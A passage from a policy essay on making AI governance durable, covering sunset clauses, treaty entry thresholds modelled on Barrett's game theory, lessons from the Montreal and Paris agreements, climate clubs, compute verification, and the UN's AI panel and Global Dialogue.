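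Very harsh automatic consequences can make a law more likely to be repealed. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which set yearly limits on the budget deficit and cut spending automatically if the government exceeded them. The required cuts became so large that Congress loosened the limits in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990. A government will amend a law if letting the automatic consequences take effect would be worse for it than amending the law, but it will probably put up with milder ones. An automatic ban on all new frontier models is therefore less credible than it sounds, because Congress would probably lift it within weeks. An automatic duty to test and report would be easier to leave in place.

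Another objection is that a rigid rule can lock in a mistake, as the 1984 waste law did. No treatment existed for waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. Companies could not bury this waste, and the law also restricted how long they could store it. In August 1991 the EPA had to issue a policy on how it would handle the resulting violations (EPA, 2020). Congress had assumed that a treatment would exist by the deadline, much as the EU assumed that its technical standards would.

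Legislators can limit the damage by choosing defaults that are easy to reverse, as Collingridge advised. They can also let the regulator depart from those defaults if it publishes its reasons, but they should limit how long any exception lasts. Dodd-Frank did this for mortgages by requiring the agency's own rules to take effect within a year of issue, so lenders could not lobby for indefinite extensions.

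Critics also say that these devices weaken democratic control, since voters can't remove an independent official and a new majority inherits decisions it never made. This is a serious objection to an AI regulator with power to block models, because its decisions would trade safety against economic growth and national defence, with no agreed figure like 2% to guide them. The objection applies less to the Climate Change Committee, which advises while Parliament votes. It hardly applies to default rules, which increase the legislature's control by preventing unelected agency officials from overruling it by never writing a law's details. But the legislature then has to decide for itself what the default should be, which Lipton concedes is often harder than leaving the question to an agency.

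### Review dates and expiry dates

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a law on a set date, and the law stays in force in the meantime. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Both address the concern that a law will lock in mistakes, but a sunset clause makes deferral much easier, because opponents can end the law by doing nothing.

In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years. The ban ended in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. Laws with far less opposition can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about attacks. It expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress was stuck in a budget dispute, even though the White House and industry wanted it renewed. Congress revived it six weeks later, but only until the end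 of January 2026.

A sunset clause can still be worth accepting if sceptical legislators will vote for five years of incident reporting but not for a permanent duty. The reports may persuade them. Renewal may also be easier than the first vote, because companies will have built the systems they need. In the earlier example, a law that could not pass at a cost of 10 might be renewed at a cost of 3. The lower cost won't help if renewal reopens every old argument or the vote falls during a budget crisis.

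Expiry dates are more useful on delays and exemptions than on duties. The Obernolte–Trahan bill, for example, would limit preemption to three years, so the states would get their powers back if Congress did nothing more. South Korea's grace period on fines has no such limit.

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission the power to update parts of the Act, including the computing threshold, for five years from August 2024. Before each five-year period ends, the Commission has to report on how it has used the power, which is then "tacitly extended" for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. Legislators can regularly stop the extension, but if they are too busy or divided to decide, the power stays in place. Most sunset clauses could be written this way. The requirement to review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses is weaker, because the Commission has to consider once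 a year whether the lists need changing but doesn't have to propose anything.

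## International agreements designed to last

Deadlines and default rules can hold a government to its own plans, but they can't assure it that rival governments will act too. A treaty can provide that assurance if enough states join, comply and stay. Most of the experience with designing such treaties comes from environmental agreements, where each state also has a reason to leave the effort to others.

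### How many states must join

An entry-into-force threshold is the number or kind of states that must join before a treaty binds any of them. The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why thresholds matter when no world government can make states comply.

Suppose ten states are each considering a rule. Each state that adopts it loses 4 units, but every state, including the adopter, gains 1. A state that acts alone gets 1 − 4 = −3, so none does. If all ten acted, each would get 10 − 4 = 6.

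Now suppose a treaty binds its members only once five have joined. With five members, each gets 5 − 4 = 1. No member gains by leaving, because the treaty would then lapse and it would get nothing. But the other five states have no reason to join, because each gets 5 as an outsider and would get only 2 as the sixth member.

A treaty that all ten states must join would give each of them 6, but it relies on a threat to abandon it if any state refuses. That threat is not credible, because the other nine would still get 5 each by going ahead. A state that realizes this would stay out and get 9. A threshold of six fails for the same reason, since the five remaining members would get 1 each by carrying on. Four members would get nothing by carrying on, so their threat to give up is credible. Five is therefore the largest group that no member would gain by leaving.

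The size of that group depends on the cost of the rule:

| Cost of the rule | Members of a stable treaty | Total gain for all ten states | Total gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

Barrett concluded from models like this one that treaties attract nearly every country when there is little to gain from cooperating, but few when there is a lot to gain, because a small group then finds it worthwhile to act while the rest free ride.

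Thresholds work better in an assurance game. If a rule is worth nothing unless all ten states adopt it, nine really would abandon it if the tenth refused, so a threshold of ten is credible. A ban on superintelligence might be like this, except that only the few states able to build it would need to join.

A treaty can also base its threshold on a measure other than the number of states, such as computing power. Tanner and colleagues report the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If a treaty required its members to hold two-thirds of this power, it could take effect without China but not without the United States. Any threshold above 85% would require both countries to join.

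Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Thirty years later, it is still not in force. Like the Easter Act, it depends on a condition that nobody has to meet. States built the treaty's monitoring stations anyway, and these detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

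### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect after at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had joined. Every UN member now belongs to it, and the members have phased out about 99% of the listed chemicals. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

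Members may not trade the listed chemicals, or certain products containing them, with non-members. Without trade restrictions, a state in the ten-state example gets 3 more by staying out than by joining, however many members there are. A trade penalty of more than 3 makes joining better. If each member's restrictions cost an outsider 0.5, seven members are enough to bring in the rest, and once all ten have joined, none gains by leaving. If the agreement took effect only after seven states had joined, no state would have to comply before the penalty was large enough to bring in the others.

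The members can also tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list without a new treaty. They try for consensus first. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries, and it binds all members, including those that voted against it. The original text required only that CFC consumption be halved by the end of the century. Changes in 1990 and 1992 moved rich countries to an almost complete phase-out by 1996. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

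It also helped that a fund paid developing countries' costs and that chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Velasco and colleagues credit some of the success to the treaty's clearly defined scope.

The tightening procedure would suit AI well, because thresholds based on computing power go out of date. Members could vote each year on a new figure without renegotiating the treaty. Trade measures could work through advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons. If Beijing doubted that joining a safety treaty would end those restrictions, it would have little reason to join. AI companies also have no obvious substitute for their most capable models. A manufacturer that stopped making CFCs could sell its customers another refrigerant, but an AI company that gave up its most capable model might lose its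 customers to a competitor.

### The Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own climate target. Every five years it must submit a new target, which should go further than the last. The agreement sets no penalty for a weak or missed target. Before it could take effect, at least 55 states that together produced at least 55% of global emissions had to join. It took effect within eleven months of being adopted.

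Only 13 of the Paris Agreement's 195 members submitted their 2035 climate targets by the February 2025 deadline. By the end of September, 64 had done so. China and the EU submitted theirs in November, just before that year's climate conference, so the conference seems to have been a more effective deadline than the official one.

The Paris Agreement has had mixed results. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, down from the 3 to 3.5°C forecast when states adopted the agreement. If states fully carried out their pledges, warming would be 2.3 to 2.5°C, still above the agreed limit of "well below" 2°C. Global emissions reached a record high in 2024. Some of the improvement in the forecast would have happened without the agreement, because solar panels and batteries became much cheaper, although national targets helped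 create the market for them.

The Paris Agreement has at least survived. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the other parties continued without it. The agreement may have lasted partly because it requires so little, since a state that chooses its own target rarely needs to leave.

A cycle like this would help with AI because nobody currently has to report on promises made at earlier summits. Governments would have had to submit their Seoul thresholds by a set date or be listed as having failed to. Five years would be much too long between rounds, though. AI safety also has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it would be hard to tell whether a new pledge was stronger than the old one. Negotiators could instead use things that anyone can count, such as the share of new frontier models that an independent body tests before release,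 or the number of days a developer has to report an incident.

### Climate clubs

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a stronger incentive in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, the only stable agreement without a tariff cut emissions very little. With a small tariff, a large group of regions joined and stayed. But participation was harder to sustain at higher carbon prices, even with a 10% tariff, the highest he tried.

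The ten-state example gives the same result. The penalty has to exceed the cost of the rule minus the state's own benefit from it. If the rule cost 9 instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 8. A club therefore suits a testing or reporting duty better than a moratorium.

Governments have not built the club that Nordhaus described. The G7 started a "Climate Club" that has dozens of members but no penalty for staying out. The EU now charges for the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel and cement, whether or not the exporting country belongs to a club.

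Two AI clubs were forming in 2026, and neither was about safety. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the summer, according to Tanner and colleagues. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, and participants at the July policy meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe saw no clear commitments in the Chinese organisation.

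Controlling access to AI gives a club's leaders leverage. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep getting American frontier models. Washington could make that access depend on safety rules. But the countries with the most leverage are also those a safety club would most need to bind. A club of other countries could still set conditions for selling AI in its members' markets, which would cover American and Chinese companies without the consent of the US or Chinese government.

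### Checking compliance

Verification is the hardest part of these agreements to apply to AI. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. It took more than five years to notice the cheating, but any country could sample the air for evidence of it. Outsiders can also estimate a state's carbon emissions from its fuel use.

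Satellites can find a large data centre and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show whether its chips are training a forbidden AI model or answering customers' questions. China also will not accept inspections that expose how its models work.

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a partial solution to this problem in 2023. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would check a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that its training records matched the fingerprints. In principle, inspectors could do this without taking the model away. But they would need to know where the chips were, and rival governments would have to trust the hardware. A state could also hide a small training run more easily than a large one, so violations would become harder to catch as developers need less computing power to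 train equally capable models.

Released products are much easier to check than secret training, where the temptation to cheat is greatest, so the first agreements will probably cover the products and leave out the training.

### A more permanent summit series

The existing summits would be a cheaper place to start than a new treaty. Just before the Paris AI summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed giving the series two tracks. A core group of countries with major AI developers or expertise would deal with the governance of advanced AI, with the leading companies taking part. A wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The other proposals concern continuity, and an update that Velasco and colleagues published in July 2026 repeats most of them:

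| | Proposal in January 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Countries bid and the core group votes two years ahead; past, present and next hosts plan together | Hosts announced through 2028 |
| Secretariat | A small lasting team plus the host's own staff | Still ad hoc |
| Agenda | The core group keeps a roadmap for several years | Still up to the host |
| Between summits | Technical and ministerial meetings that check progress on earlier promises | Still a recommendation |

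The update argues that the summit series now needs "institutional maturity", so that growing public participation does not displace sustained work on frontier AI. It describes the UN's new Dialogue on AI as a change since the first paper, which already recommended regular contact between the summits and the UN.

These reforms might have helped save the Seoul thresholds, but they would not have guaranteed it. Each government could have been asked for a draft at a meeting in the autumn of 2024, and a permanent team would have noticed if none arrived. The core group would also have set the agenda for advanced AI. But under the 2025 proposal, the host keeps "final authority" over what its summit produces, so France could still have left the thresholds out. Having to do so in front of the governments that had promised them would have been a weak deterrent.

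The core group would be easier to run than a gathering of 90 countries, and China, which is not listed among the Seoul signatories, would almost certainly meet its criteria. The first paper's many authors included experts from British, American and Chinese institutions. One author, Henry de Zoete, now directs Britain's AI Security Institute. Not every author endorsed every recommendation, but specialists in rival countries did put their names to the same design.

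### Treaties drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaties that they could adopt quickly after an AI disaster. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, an agreement on refrigerant gases that began as an American-led draft. Negotiators also held informal talks where they could try out ideas without committing their governments.

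In their view, such a treaty would need three features. First, states must settle its scope, main obligations and language in advance, and agree in general terms how to manage compliance. Second, it should consist of modules, so that governments can use the parts that fit the crisis. Third, it should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Governments could also agree on "red lines" that trigger a set procedure when crossed. For example, using AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a requirement to report the threat.

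Nuclear safety offers a closer precedent than refrigerants. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention that requires them to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They moved so fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The convention needed only three states to take effect and was in force by the end of October. A similar convention on AI incidents would take fairly little effort to prepare and would not require anyone to slow AI development.

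A draft treaty gives governments a text to adopt when a policy window opens, but it can also postpone the hardest decisions. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest leaving difficult questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty to the later phase when governments approve the treaty and bring it into force. This makes drafting easier in quiet times, but negotiators would then face those questions in the middle of a crisis, possibly while blaming each other for it. The Kigali negotiators had a big advantage because they were amending a treaty that already had members, a fund and trade measures.

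Some preparation does not need a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's technology office could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders. Officials can do this within their existing mandates, without waiting for parliaments to find time to approve it.

### The Council of Europe's convention

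One binding treaty on AI already exists, though it is not mainly about frontier models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must assess its risks. The convention had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

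A state must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound. The convention takes effect about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Its Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists no date of entry into force for the EU. Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland had signed but not ratified. The United States signed under President Biden and has not ratified either.

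The threshold is low enough that the convention will probably take effect, but it would do little about the dangers of frontier AI. It exempts national defence and lets states exempt national security. It mostly leaves out research and development before release, and each state can choose how to deal with private companies. For the EU, the convention is what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call a shallow treaty, because ratification demands little beyond what the AI Act already requires.

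Even a shallow treaty can make it harder for governments to weaken their AI rules. Once the convention is in force, the EU could repeal most of the AI Act only if it kept some equivalent protection or left the treaty. But a member can leave with about three months' notice, so the extra obstacle is small.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies have far more members but cannot bind them. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, no more than two of whom may share a nationality or employer. They publish one report a year, which must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all 193 UN members. Neither body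 may deal with military AI, and the UN must fund both from existing budgets and voluntary donations.

The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members. The United States demanded a vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the two bodies "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". China's delegate wanted the panel to focus on helping countries build their own AI capacity.

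The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, its co-chairs counted 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

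UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs found: AI has promise and risks, divides between countries persist, human rights and children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. It would be hard for any government to breach these points. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also noted that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

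The next Dialogue will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have the harder task of consulting governments and seeking "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a wider UN review in September 2027, at which the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

This review could work like a sunset clause. The panel's members serve until February 2029, but according to Tanner and colleagues, the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. If governments can't agree on the Dialogue's future, it may stop meeting. António Guterres, who championed both bodies, is stepping down as Secretary-General after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a long list of his initiatives for his successor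 to carry forward, including a pledge on child safety and a global fund for AI.

### Agreements without the United States and China

Critics can reasonably ask what any of this achieves if the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, don't consent. Wilkinson and colleagues write that recent efforts at AI governance "risk documenting this reality, instead of shaping it". The first Dialogue largely fits that description. Participants at the July policy meeting doubted that the UN would produce much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific issues.

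A treaty can change behaviour without the great powers, even some behaviour outside its membership. The United States, China and Russia never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which took effect in 1999. It now has more than 160 members, which have destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the United States hardly used them in the two decades after the treaty took effect. But in 2025 and early 2026 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty because they feared an attack from Russia, which was using mines in Ukraine.

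If the United States or China stayed out, a limit on training frontier models would be much more fragile than the landmine treaty, because most members would have no frontier developers to restrain and those that did would fear falling behind. Common rules on testing and incident reporting would be more likely to last, because they are worth having even when other countries refuse them.

The United States and China have also agreed on a narrow point before, when Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not binding, and neither side gave up anything it wanted. Participants at the July meeting suggested similarly specific subjects for cooperation, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model and how to report AI risks that could spread through the financial system. Both governments belong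 to the G20, where Britain hopes to agree its Manchester Compact, and to the Financial Stability Board, so they could start without creating a new organisation.
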